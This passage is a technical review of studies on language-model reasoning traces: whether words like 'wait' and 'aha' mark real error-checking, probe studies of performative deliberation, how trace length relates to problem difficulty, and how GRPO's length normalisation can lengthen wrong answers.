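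The findings may also apply only to certain models. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and the two models whose data they edited had both trained on model-written traces that often had similar openings. They also studied only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model (zero-RL), so training with more stages may add abilities that no opening could bring out. Zeng and colleagues have some evidence that even simple zero-RL can do more than make existing good responses more likely. With up to 128 attempts at each problem, the trained Mistral-Small-24B still solved at least 13 percentage points more problems than the base model. If training had only made existing good responses more likely, that gap should have shrunk as the number of attempts grew.

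### From origin to meaning

The origin of "wait" weakens DeepSeek's claim that reflection arose spontaneously. A model may write "wait" more often during training because it had already copied the word from traces and training then rewarded responses that contained it. Kou and colleagues therefore ask anyone who reports an "aha moment" to state how often the base model used "wait".

A model may have learned "wait" from human text, but the word may still have a function, since people also learn it from others and use it to report mistakes. The "chicken" experiment doesn't change this, because human words are mostly arbitrary too. If English speakers had always said "chicken" where they now say "wait", the word would signal doubt just as well. Inherited words can acquire a use when people, or training, connect them with what comes before and after.

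An increase in a word's frequency during reinforcement learning also doesn't prove that the word is useful, because training rewards every token of a successful response. The disappearance of "wait" from the Qwen model shows that one small model could do without a word it had recently learned, but OLMo-3 may have come to rely on the same word.

Even if a model learned to write "wait" from its training data, the word could still signal an error, prompt a recheck whether or not there is one, or be a habit with no effect. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more often after an inserted error than after correct steps, which is hard to explain if the word is only a habit.

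## Do reflective phrases mark a change in what the model does?

If "wait" or "aha" marks a real correction, we might expect responses with such words to be more accurate than those without them. Several groups have compared the two, and most found little or no advantage.

### Accuracy with and without reflection

Liu and colleagues tested R1-Zero as well as DeepSeek's base model. For R1-Zero, they chose questions on which at least one of eight responses showed reflection, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of the reflective responses with that of the rest. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This result is compatible with reflection having a small benefit, because if it had none, some questions would end in a tie and the reflective responses would be more accurate on fewer than half. Liu and colleagues concluded only that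 reflection doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, and they allow that it may help during training by making the model explore more.

The results look worse for models that answer questions about images. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two models that others had trained from it with reinforcement learning. The study sampled 16 responses to each problem in MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, and searched them for expressions such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check". All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives each model's overall score on MathVision.

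| Model | Responses with reflective words | Accuracy of those responses | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.07 | 20.17 | 24.87 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6.59 | 18.98 | 26.61 |
| MM-Eureka | 11.98 | 18.68 | 28.36 |

The two trained models used reflective words more often and scored higher overall, but their reflective responses were slightly less accurate than those of the original model. The researchers suggest that the "aha moment" may be a mirage. However, their comparison doesn't adjust for problem difficulty. Harder problems could lead to both more reflective words and more wrong answers, without the reflection causing the errors.

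A much larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), does adjust for this. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Llama models on cryptic crosswords, mathematics, and Rush Hour, a puzzle where the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They collected over a million traces from many stages of training and used GPT-4o to look for "shifts", places where the trace had both an explicit cue such as "wait" and a change of strategy.

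| Model and task | Traces with a shift (%) | Accuracy without a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0 | 45.7 | 28.2 |

For the smallest model, the paper also gives combined figures of 2.6% accuracy with a shift and 16.4% without. These are misleading because over 80% of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, accuracy was 18 points lower with a shift. Comparing traces on the same problem and adjusting for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, reduced the gap to about 8 points. More than half of the gap therefore came from differences in which problems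 and temperatures produced shifts.

The remaining 8 points don't prove that shifts do harm either. Some attempts at a problem go badly from the start, and those give a model more to reconsider. In their abstract, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call shifts "symptoms of unstable inference behavior", which fits the evidence better than their statement elsewhere that shifts are generally harmful. The crossword results are too uncertain to settle the question. In one analysis, the shifted traces were 10.5 points ahead, and in another, of the same number of traces, they were 6.2 points behind. Neither difference was statistically significant once the researchers compared similar cases.

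They also tested a strict definition of an "aha moment". The model must have failed the problem at every earlier stage of training and rarely changed strategy on it, and its traces that change strategy must now be more accurate than its traces overall. Only 1.79% of samples qualified. But the definition excludes a model that could already reconsider usefully before training began, so it tests DeepSeek's account of sudden learning more than whether reflection works.

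The same detector found very few shifts in the traces of DeepSeek-R1, at most 0.25% by one count and about 5% by another. Yet Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often starts a new cycle of reconsideration with "wait". Most of R1's uses of the word apparently didn't come with a change of strategy clear enough for GPT-4o to flag, though the detector was set to report no shift when in doubt.

### Second thoughts after a first answer

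Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep writing. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this extra text changes the answer in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, including R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that contained a possible final answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of its marks. The researchers counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

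Over 90% of the reflections kept the answer that the trace had reached, right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. We would expect the opposite from a person who checks her work when she has reason to doubt it.

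The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is. It includes reflections that follow a correct first answer, when there is nothing to correct. A trace that states its answer six times also adds five reflections to the total, though one correction would be enough. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and reflection raises accuracy by 3 points, reflection corrects a net 3 out of every 20 wrong answers. That 15% rate is still poor for a method of checking answers, but it is much higher than 2%.

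Kang and colleagues also tried stopping traces early, once a few plausible answers had appeared. This reduced the number of tokens by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%, so the text they cut did contribute a little.

Reflective text seems to be more useful as training material. The group cut off correct traces from R1 and Qwen3-8B at each appearance of an answer, from the first to the sixth, and had the original model write a final response. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the most reflective traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least reflective ones. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that the longer traces showed the models more ways to approach each problem.

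Kang and colleagues' definition leaves out any "wait" that comes before the first answer. If a model corrects a mistake halfway through a calculation, they count the correction as part of the first try. The study is therefore good evidence that reflective phrases after a finished answer are mostly routine, but it provides little evidence about those that come earlier.

### Taking the words out and putting them in

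A more direct test is to stop a model from writing "wait" and similar words by setting their probability to zero at every step. Kou and colleagues summarise two such studies from 2025 with conflicting results. In one, Chenlong Wang and colleagues banned 17 words, and models trained with reinforcement learning lost little accuracy. In the other, Chen Qian and colleagues found that suppressing what they call thinking tokens reduced accuracy.

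Neither result shows what the words do. If accuracy holds up, the banned word may have been only a verbal habit, or "however" may have served the same purpose. Yahan Yu and colleagues found in 2026 that banning the markers does not necessarily remove the reflection. If accuracy falls, the model may have depended on the word, or the ban may have made it produce awkward text unlike anything in its training. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues concluded that many whole steps in a trace are "decorative", but that finding is not limited to steps containing reflective words such as "wait".

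Adding a reflective phrase can improve a model's answers. In a second experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let each model finish its response, then queried it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Out of 320,000 pairs of first and second answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. In crosswords, accuracy rose by only 0.45 points, because nearly as many answers became wrong as became right. The gains were larger when the model's first response had shown more uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spread probability over possible next tokens.

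The same models that showed no visible gain from spontaneous shifts in mathematics did better when prompted to reconsider. This makes it hard to argue that the words can have no effect on these models. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cue's wording from the benefit of a second attempt, so a neutral cue might have helped as well.

Kou and colleagues did compare "Wait," with a neutral cue, "Next,", in an experiment on OLMo-3. They inserted one or the other after a *correct* step and had a language model judge whether the continuation revised that step. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 revised it in 20.8% of cases following "Wait," and 5.5% following "Next,", compared with 11.7% and 5.0% in the base model. Taken at face value, these results show that "Wait," prompts a recheck and that reinforcement learning strengthened that effect.

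The researchers call the test inconclusive. When human experts labelled 40 of the continuations, the judge had missed nearly three quarters of the revisions they found. An automatic check for changed numbers, meant to work without a judge, also failed, because a stronger model confirmed only 5 of 50 flagged changes.

### Planted errors

Kou and colleagues put more trust in the test that doesn't use a judge. They took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. OLMo-3 then continued both versions, and a program recorded whether a reflective marker appeared within the next two sentences.

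| | "Wait" after an error (%) | "Wait" after correct steps (%) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1 | 19.9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7 | 25.4 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals. Think of "wait" as a smoke alarm. The first column gives its hit rate and the second its false-alarm rate. An alarm could catch more fires because it had become better at telling smoke from steam, or just because someone had turned it up so that it went off at everything. The theory separates these with two formulas:

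sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at 0, higher percentages positive and lower ones negative. Before reinforcement learning, z(47.1%) is about −0.07 and z(19.9%) is about −0.85. The sensitivity is the difference between them, about 0.77. The criterion is half their sum with the sign reversed, 0.46. A sensitivity of 0 would mean that "wait" was equally common after errors and after correct steps. A positive criterion means that the model tends not to write "wait", and a negative one means that it tends to write it.

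Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 better at telling errors from correct steps (higher sensitivity) and more likely to write "wait" whatever came before (a lower criterion). Kou and colleagues' result refuted their own prediction that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common.

The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of training. Sensitivity changed much less in versions of OLMo-3 that had learned from reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. For any reflective marker, it rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter version and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in a 32-billion-parameter version.

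This is good evidence that a model can write "wait" in response to a mistake. But the researchers planted only arithmetic errors, which are easier to notice than a misread question or a bad choice of method. They also recorded only whether the word appeared, not whether the model then fixed the mistake.

### When the judge is a language model

Counting actual revisions is harder, and most researchers use a language model to do it. Kou and colleagues' human experts found a rise in OLMo-3's revisions, while the language-model judge reported a fall. The judge's labels for individual sentences still matched the experts' fairly well, with a kappa of 0.64. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect.) But the judge greatly overcounted revisions in the base model's text and counted roughly the right number later in training, which turned the rise into a fall.

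The experts labelled few sentences, so the true share of revisions at the later stage could plausibly be from 4% to 36%. The result is still a serious warning for the other studies here. In the study by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, GPT-4o agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.79, which is better but doesn't rule out the same problem. If a judge's errors depend on the style of the text, they can bias any comparison between models, or stages of training, that write in different styles.

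### Reading the answer inside the network

Another way to test a reflective phrase is to look at what the network is computing when it appears. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to extract information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The probes predicted which of four answers R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would eventually choose, using the activations up to any given point in the trace. The researchers call this prediction the model's belief.

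For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same part of the trace and reported which answer, if any, the text had reached. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall of facts, the probe could usually predict R1's answer from the start, long before Gemini could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe and Gemini improved together as the trace went on. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative because the text looks like deliberation when the answer is already available inside the network.

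In one performative case, the question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one answer over 90% probability before the trace began. The trace then opened with a remark about needing to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction stayed the same.

The result was different for a question about Python. The probe first predicted the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the trace began discussing the difference between Python 2 and Python 3. The trace then changed to the correct answer, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same time.

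To see which pattern is typical of reflective phrases, the group had Gemini label every step in R1's MMLU traces that reconsidered something, backtracked or announced a realisation. In 215 of the 522 traces, the probe gave one answer at least 90% confidence throughout. These confident traces had 20 reflective steps per 1,000, compared with 45 in the others. Steps labelled as realisations, the closest category to "aha", occurred 4 times per 1,000 steps in the confident traces and 9 times in the others.

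Reflective steps were more than twice as common when the probe found some uncertainty. But these figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. In the confident traces, one step in 50 still looked like doubt or discovery, even though the probe detected neither.

The timing is even less clear. Boppana and colleagues checked whether reflective steps came within ten steps of a jump in the probe's prediction. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as at other times, as we would expect if the model wrote them after the change had already happened. On GPQA this pattern disappeared. For gpt-oss, the reflective steps tended to come before the jumps, so writing them may have helped to cause the change. The results also depended heavily on the length of the window, and the researchers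 concluded that there was no consistent pattern.

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. These probes also tracked only the choice among four answers, so they would miss a "wait" that corrected a mistake without changing that choice. Resampling can test whether a sentence affects the answer. Researchers regenerate a trace many times from that sentence and see how the final answers change. Paul Bogdan and colleagues used such methods in *Thought Anchors* to identify which sentences matter most to the answer. Boppana and colleagues consider resampling effective but think it takes too much compute for a thorough study of models as large as R1.

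Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, looked for uncertainty in the probabilities of the words. In models trained on R1's traces, sentences such as "Is that possible?" had lower average probability than sentences that restated the question, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was less certain. This is weak evidence, because the probability of a sentence doesn't measure how likely the model is to be right. A restated fact is easy to predict because it has appeared before, whereas many other sentences could have come in place of "Is that possible?" In mathematics, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro even found fewer shifts in the more uncertain traces.

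### Can one more token make a difference?

Kambhampati's group argues that "aha" can't indicate a change in the model's inner state, because the forward pass that produces it and the next one differ by only one token of input. Whether this is right depends on what counts as an inner state.

It could mean a memory separate from the text, in which a solution develops while the model writes about something else. The group is right that a model has no such memory, since a program could recompute every stored value from the text.

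But an inner state could also mean the network's activations, which do change as the text grows. In the planted-error test, planting a single mistake in the opening raised the share of continuations with "wait" from 25% to 74%. A network computes the probability of its next word from its activations, so the activations must have differed with and without the mistake. They also changed in the Python example, where the answer that the probe could read from them switched partway through.

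The group's argument compares the model just before and just after it writes "wait", which are the wrong moments to compare. Someone who says "ouch" is in much the same state just before and just after saying it, because the injury came earlier. Likewise, if "wait" is a response to an error, the relevant change happens when the network processes the faulty line. To find that change, we have to compare forward passes before and after that line.

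A small change to the text can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues nearly doubled OLMo-3's accuracy by choosing its first two tokens. The inserted "Wait," may have worked similarly, by making a revision more likely, though that experiment was inconclusive.

The group's doubts about "aha" are better founded than this argument for them. The planted-error test measured only whether the model responded to a mistake, not whether it had suddenly found a solution. Noticing that 12 × 4 isn't 46 is useful, but it isn't a sudden insight. There is little evidence about "aha" apart from the realisations that Gemini labelled, which were rare and had no consistent timing.

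### Signals and habits

The planted-error test found that "wait" is more likely after an error, and *First Try Matters* found that second thoughts rarely correct anything. These findings can both be right if errors are rare. Suppose that one step in 20 contains an error, and that OLMo-3 writes "wait" at the rates measured after reinforcement learning. In 1,000 steps, 50 have errors, and "wait" follows about 37 of them. It also follows about 241 of the 950 correct steps. So only 13% of the uses of "wait" follow an error, even though OLMo-3 is nearly three times as likely to write it after an error as after a correct step. If half the steps had errors, the share would be 74%.

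A word like "wait" can therefore be a useful signal in the middle of a difficult calculation, even though it may be mostly noise on an easy problem. It is most likely to be a habit when it follows a finished answer to an easy question, where models reflect most and change their answers least, or when a probe could have predicted the answer from the first line of the trace.

How much attention a word like "wait" deserves depends on the model and its stage of training. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about 2.4 times as often after errors as after correct steps before reinforcement learning, and about 2.9 times as often afterwards. The word became slightly stronger evidence of an error, even though it also appeared more often after correct steps. Kou and colleagues recommend measuring both rates again for each version of a model. A word that appears equally often after errors and correct steps is not evidence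 of an error, even if it sounds thoughtful.

A trace without "wait" may still contain errors that the network could have flagged. Kou and colleagues cite other research in which a model's activations revealed mistakes that its text never mentioned.

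## Does a longer trace mean a harder problem or more effort?

DeepSeek plotted R1-Zero's average response length and called it "thinking time". This interpretation combines three claims: that models write longer traces on harder problems, that the extra tokens do useful work, and that a model whose traces grow during training is learning to reason. Any of these could be true without the others. A model might write more on hard problems without the extra tokens helping it. Training that penalized wrong answers less when they were long would produce longer wrong answers, whether or not the model had learned to reason.

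A longer trace always means more computation, because each token takes another forward pass. The dispute is over what the extra passes accomplish. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that people came to treat token counts as a measure of a problem's difficulty largely because companies charge for output by the token, and much of a reasoning model's output is intermediate tokens.

### Mazes and open grids

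Kambhampati's group (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025, *Performative Thinking?*) tested the link between trace length and problem difficulty with one of its maze models, which had learned to imitate correct A* traces on Wilson mazes. The group measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A* needs to solve it, which is proportional to the length of A*'s own trace, and compared that number with the length of the model's trace.

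Valmeekam and colleagues later calculated two kinds of correlation for both this model and the one trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. A rank correlation shows how closely the two measures agree on the order of the mazes, and a linear correlation shows how close the points lie to a straight line. For both, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
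|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Wilson | Random walls | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wilson | All five kinds | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Random walls | All five kinds | 0.51 | 0.20 |

On familiar mazes, the rank correlation between trace length and difficulty was 0.98. The linear correlation was much lower, probably because a few traces ran far too long, and outliers like these affect a linear correlation more than a rank correlation. But the 0.98 is not evidence that the model adjusted its effort to the maze. The researchers had trained it to reproduce A* traces and then defined difficulty by the length of those traces, so any model that imitated them well would write more for harder mazes.

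The correlation of 0.02 is also less informative than it looks, because the Wilson model solved none of the mazes with random walls. Every trace in that comparison came from a failed attempt, and the length of a failed search may have little to do with how long a successful one would have been. Unfamiliar mazes that the model could often solve, such as those with long corridors, would be a fairer test.

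Palod and colleagues also gave the model 100 grids with no walls, where a person would simply move towards the goal. The model solved 5 of them, and on some of the easiest it kept generating until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The researchers concluded that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it requires.

The open grids are a clear counterexample to the idea that a long trace means a hard problem, though they are less trivial for A* than for a person. In an open grid, every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal has the same value of f, so A* may explore many of them, depending on how it breaks ties. The grids were also very hard for this model, which had trained only on mazes. If "hard" means that the model is likely to fail, the long traces did go with hard problems. The test rules out reading length as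 a measure of how many steps a problem needs. A long trace may mean that the problem needs many steps or is unlike anything the model trained on.

These maze models learned only by imitating training examples, which determined how long a trace should be. Nothing determines the length of R1's traces as directly, so the maze results can't show whether large reasoning models' traces get longer as problems get harder.

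### Token counts and human response times

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, 2025), De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues compared the number of tokens in models' traces with the time people took on the same problems. The study covered seven reasoning tasks, and longer traces went with longer human response times. According to the abstract of an earlier version with four tasks, this held both between problems of the same type and between types.

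The correlation with human response times is better evidence than the mazes that trace length follows difficulty, because those times are independent of the models' traces. But the relationship can be loose. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, a June 2026 reanalysis of the data, reports rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 between trace length and human response time for five reasoning models on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which people edit coloured grids. Someone who used trace length to guess which of two puzzles had taken people longer would be right roughly 55% to 60% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, the correlation was −0.05.

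*Humans Disengage* summarises three letters in PNAS that disputed what the finding means. Dujmović objected that a correlation in behaviour doesn't establish that people and models use similar mechanisms. Vankov and colleagues found that increasing a model's reasoning effort hardly changed its accuracy in five of six tasks. Hu suggested that intermediate tokens may be "performative scaffolding" that need not directly record how much work a problem takes. De Varda and colleagues replied to Dujmović that the similarity in how much work problems take people and models is a real pattern that needs explaining. They replied to Vankov and colleagues that traces are linked to accuracy and capture important aspects of a problem's complexity. They left open what kind of algorithm explains the pattern.

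Dujmović's objection is right. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes a person longer than multiplying two-digit numbers, and it takes more lines of working in any format. A program that printed each step of long multiplication would also produce longer logs for problems that take people longer, and nobody would conclude that it thinks as people do. Trace length and the time people take could rise together because some problems require more steps.

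Vankov and colleagues' result concerns whether the extra tokens improve the answer, so it doesn't undermine the correlation across problems. More effort would also make little difference if the models were already getting nearly everything right, as the reasoning models did on arithmetic in de Varda and colleagues' data.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested whether the match between trace length and human times depends on a model's effort setting, which lets a user ask for more or less reasoning. For two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, the match was about the same at all three settings. A trace's length therefore seems to be informative when compared with other traces by the same model at the same setting. A count of 3,000 tokens means little by itself, since the same problem could get a very different count from another model or at another setting.

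### Long failures

*Humans Disengage* also compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, which can reveal differences that a correlation across problems would miss. For example, two solvers might both spend longer on hard puzzles, but one might give up early on the attempts that fail while the other keeps going.

On H-ARC, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The paper gives these differences as logarithms, 0.24 and −0.23. Without an adjustment for differences between puzzles, the models' failed traces were more than twice as long as their successful ones. Most of that gap therefore came from hard puzzles, which led to both longer traces and more failures.

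The data contain only one response from each model to each puzzle, so they allow comparison between different models on the same puzzle but don't show that any single model writes more when an attempt is going badly. The pattern was similar on a second task, which asks for everyday physical and social inferences. On a third task, about relations between objects, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when the study analysed each group separately, but each model made only five to eight mistakes.

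Some people who failed H-ARC tasks stopped early, but others worked hard and still got the answer wrong. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

On H-ARC, long failed traces also contained more hedging, including words such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. On the relations task, they contained more repeated phrases. An unusually long trace is therefore some warning that the answer may be wrong, especially if it contains a lot of hedging or repetition. A user who takes length as a sign of care would instead expect the answer to be right.

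DeepSeek-V3 doesn't generate a separate trace, but its output was also longer when it got the relations task wrong. The pattern is therefore not specific to models trained to reason.

### Harder maps and harder puzzles

The strongest models can write longer traces on harder problems and still do badly on them. In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) gave models a map of a road intersection and a photograph taken there, and asked which way the camera was facing. They sorted 200 examples into easy, medium and hard by how long people took. Gemini 3 Pro's traces got longer as the difficulty rose, but its accuracy fell from 82% to 65% to 50%. People's accuracy fell less, from 83% on the easy examples to 63% on the hard ones.

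Google doesn't publish its models' raw traces, so for Gemini, Shin and colleagues may have measured the length of an explanation written for the user instead of the hidden trace. The paper's one sample of Gemini's working, from an earlier version, is a tidy explanation in three numbered steps. The researchers left out GPT-5 because it often gave only an answer.

A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, showed no such link between length and difficulty. Before further training, its traces were long, and their length showed no clear trend from easy to hard problems. After Shin and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of Gemini's working, its traces became short and nearly constant in length, while accuracy rose from 34.3% to 39.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 43.9%, and the traces stayed short. The researchers conclude that adjusting length to difficulty and answering correctly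 are separate abilities.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that traces grew longer as its puzzles got harder, up to a point, and then became shorter on the hardest ones. The training quirk that Bubeck blames for the collapse in accuracy may also have caused the shorter traces. For models that behave this way, a short trace could mean that the problem was either easy or far too hard.

Large reasoning models tend to write more on problems that people find harder, but the tendency is loose and can disappear after fine-tuning, on unfamiliar problems and on the hardest ones.

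### The same plan in more words

Simply comparing long and short traces can't show whether extra length improves answers. Models write more on attempts that go badly, so long traces are often less accurate for reasons unrelated to their length. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) found a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy for one small Qwen3 model, which could be mistaken for evidence that writing more did harm.

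Wang and Reid dealt with this by sampling many responses to the same question from each of 25 models. They paired a shorter response with one at least 1.5 times as long, and kept the pair only if both followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden so the answers couldn't influence it. The model being tested had written both responses, so neither contained text that was unusual for it.

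The table gives the MATH-500 accuracy of the longer responses minus that of the shorter ones, in percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 was a second judge of whether the plans matched.

| Models | Difference, first judge | Difference, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Models fine-tuned by DeepSeek on R1's traces | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

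For most reasoning models, using more words for the same plan made almost no difference. DeepSeek's fine-tuned models gained slightly, but models that other developers had trained from the same base with the same teacher and recipe did not, so Wang and Reid attributed the gain to a peculiarity of DeepSeek's released versions. On easier school word problems, longer responses helped some models without reasoning training, improving one by 7.9 points.

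The researchers then had language models label the extra text without knowing which response was correct. Restating or elaborating a step was no more common when the longer response was correct than when the shorter one was. Checking a result was more common when the longer response was correct, both for DeepSeek's models and for other reasoning models. Extra tokens seem to help when they contain a check, which is a reason to read a long trace before crediting its length.

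In a second experiment, Wang and Reid had language models rewrite traces in concise and wordy versions with the same calculations. They hid the numbers so that the model completing the answer couldn't copy them. The wordy versions usually helped, typically by 1 to 4 points. In a related test, padding concise traces to the length of the wordy ones with fluent but irrelevant text recovered little or none of this benefit. Rows of dots did help DeepSeek V3 with small systems of equations, so extra forward passes can help even when the added text has no content, but apparently only for some models and tasks.

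Keeping the plan fixed also limits what the main result can show. One of the best reasons to write a long trace is to abandon a failing method and try another, but Wang and Reid could not pair such a trace with a short one that used only the first method. Their comparison shows that wordiness helps most reasoning models little, but not how much they gain from being able to switch methods.

### Steps and possibilities

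The usefulness of extra tokens also depends on what makes a problem hard. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) separated two kinds of difficulty using tasks in which a model must track something as it changes. For a ball hidden under a cup, these are the number of moves and the number of cups. They varied both kinds of difficulty across ten tasks and measured the trace length at which each model was most accurate.

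Accuracy typically rose with trace length up to a peak and then fell. The length at that peak had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps but only 0.23 with the number of possible states. The best length increased with the number of moves but changed little with the number of cups.

This result is expected if tokens store working state, because a model needs one entry per move, however many cups there are. It is also expected if the trace narrates reasoning, but it is hard to explain if the extra tokens are padding. The result also fits the school mathematics experiments, where models without relevant traces failed once problems needed many dependent steps.

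Lee and colleagues used the pattern to choose among responses. They predicted the best length for a new problem from its number of steps and states, then kept only responses close to that length. R1's accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.0%, and o3-mini's from 96.3% to 97.5%, though one small Llama model did not improve. The method requires knowing how many steps the problem has, which users seldom know.

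The fall in accuracy after the peak doesn't prove that the extra text caused mistakes. Lee and colleagues let length vary naturally, so the longest responses may have come from attempts that had already gone wrong, as in Wang and Reid's unpaired data. To test whether length itself lowers accuracy, researchers would have to randomly assign different token limits to the same model on the same problem, as *Humans Disengage* proposes.

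### More of the same or something different

A longer trace might also come from a different kind of computation rather than more of the same kind. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, looked for this in the network's activations. At any point in a response, one layer's activations form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. This position traces a path as the model generates text.

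The researchers measured how direct each path was:

directness = straight-line distance from start to end / total length of the path

A path that goes straight to its end has a directness of 1, and one that returns to its starting point has a directness of 0. But longer paths tend to be less direct even when the way of moving stays the same. If someone takes steps in random directions, her average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so her directness is about 1/10 after 100 steps and 1/100 after 10,000.

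Gjølbye and colleagues estimated the difficulty of 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic from how often 32 models solved each one. Harder problems had less direct paths in the raw data, but more direct paths after the researchers corrected for length. They also compared six reasoning models with similar models trained only to follow instructions. The table shows the typical correlation between difficulty and corrected directness.

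| Problems | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.24 |

In programming, then, reasoning models behaved differently on harder problems in a way that their longer traces alone don't explain. This difference was small in mathematics and almost absent in logic. Where the link with difficulty was stronger, language models that labelled the traces also found more changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

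The study shows why length is a poor measure of effort. Two traces with the same number of tokens can come from quite different computations, and simply comparing long and short traces can give the wrong direction for the difference. The study is not evidence that the computation was more useful or more humanlike, because it isn't clear what a more direct path means for solving a problem.

### How training can lengthen wrong answers

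DeepSeek's main evidence that R1-Zero was learning to think for longer was that its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Liu and colleagues showed that a detail of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the training formula, can cause some growth of this kind.

GRPO divides each response's advantage, its score relative to its group, by the number of tokens in the response. Leaving out the terms that limit the size of each adjustment, the weight on each token is

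weight per token = A / L

where A is the response's advantage and L is its length in tokens. A penalty of 1 spread over 100 tokens costs each token 0.01, while the same penalty spread over 1,000 tokens costs each token only 0.001.

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, A = +1 | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |
| Wrong answer, A = −1 | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |

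Suppose two wrong responses begin the same way, but one stops after 100 tokens and the other continues to 1,000. Training penalizes stopping with a weight of 1/100 and continuing with a weight of only 1/1,000, so the model becomes relatively more likely to continue. When both responses are right, training rewards each token of the shorter one more strongly, so the model becomes relatively more likely to stop.

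The formula therefore favours long wrong answers and short right ones. Because the advantages within a group add up to zero, the two effects could partly cancel in the average length. The clearest sign of the bias is wrong answers getting longer, especially once accuracy has stopped improving.

Other teams had seen responses grow with PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't divide by length, but this may not be independent support for DeepSeek's account. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source versions of PPO, including two from projects that had reproduced R1-Zero's growth, and found that all five divided by length anyway. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

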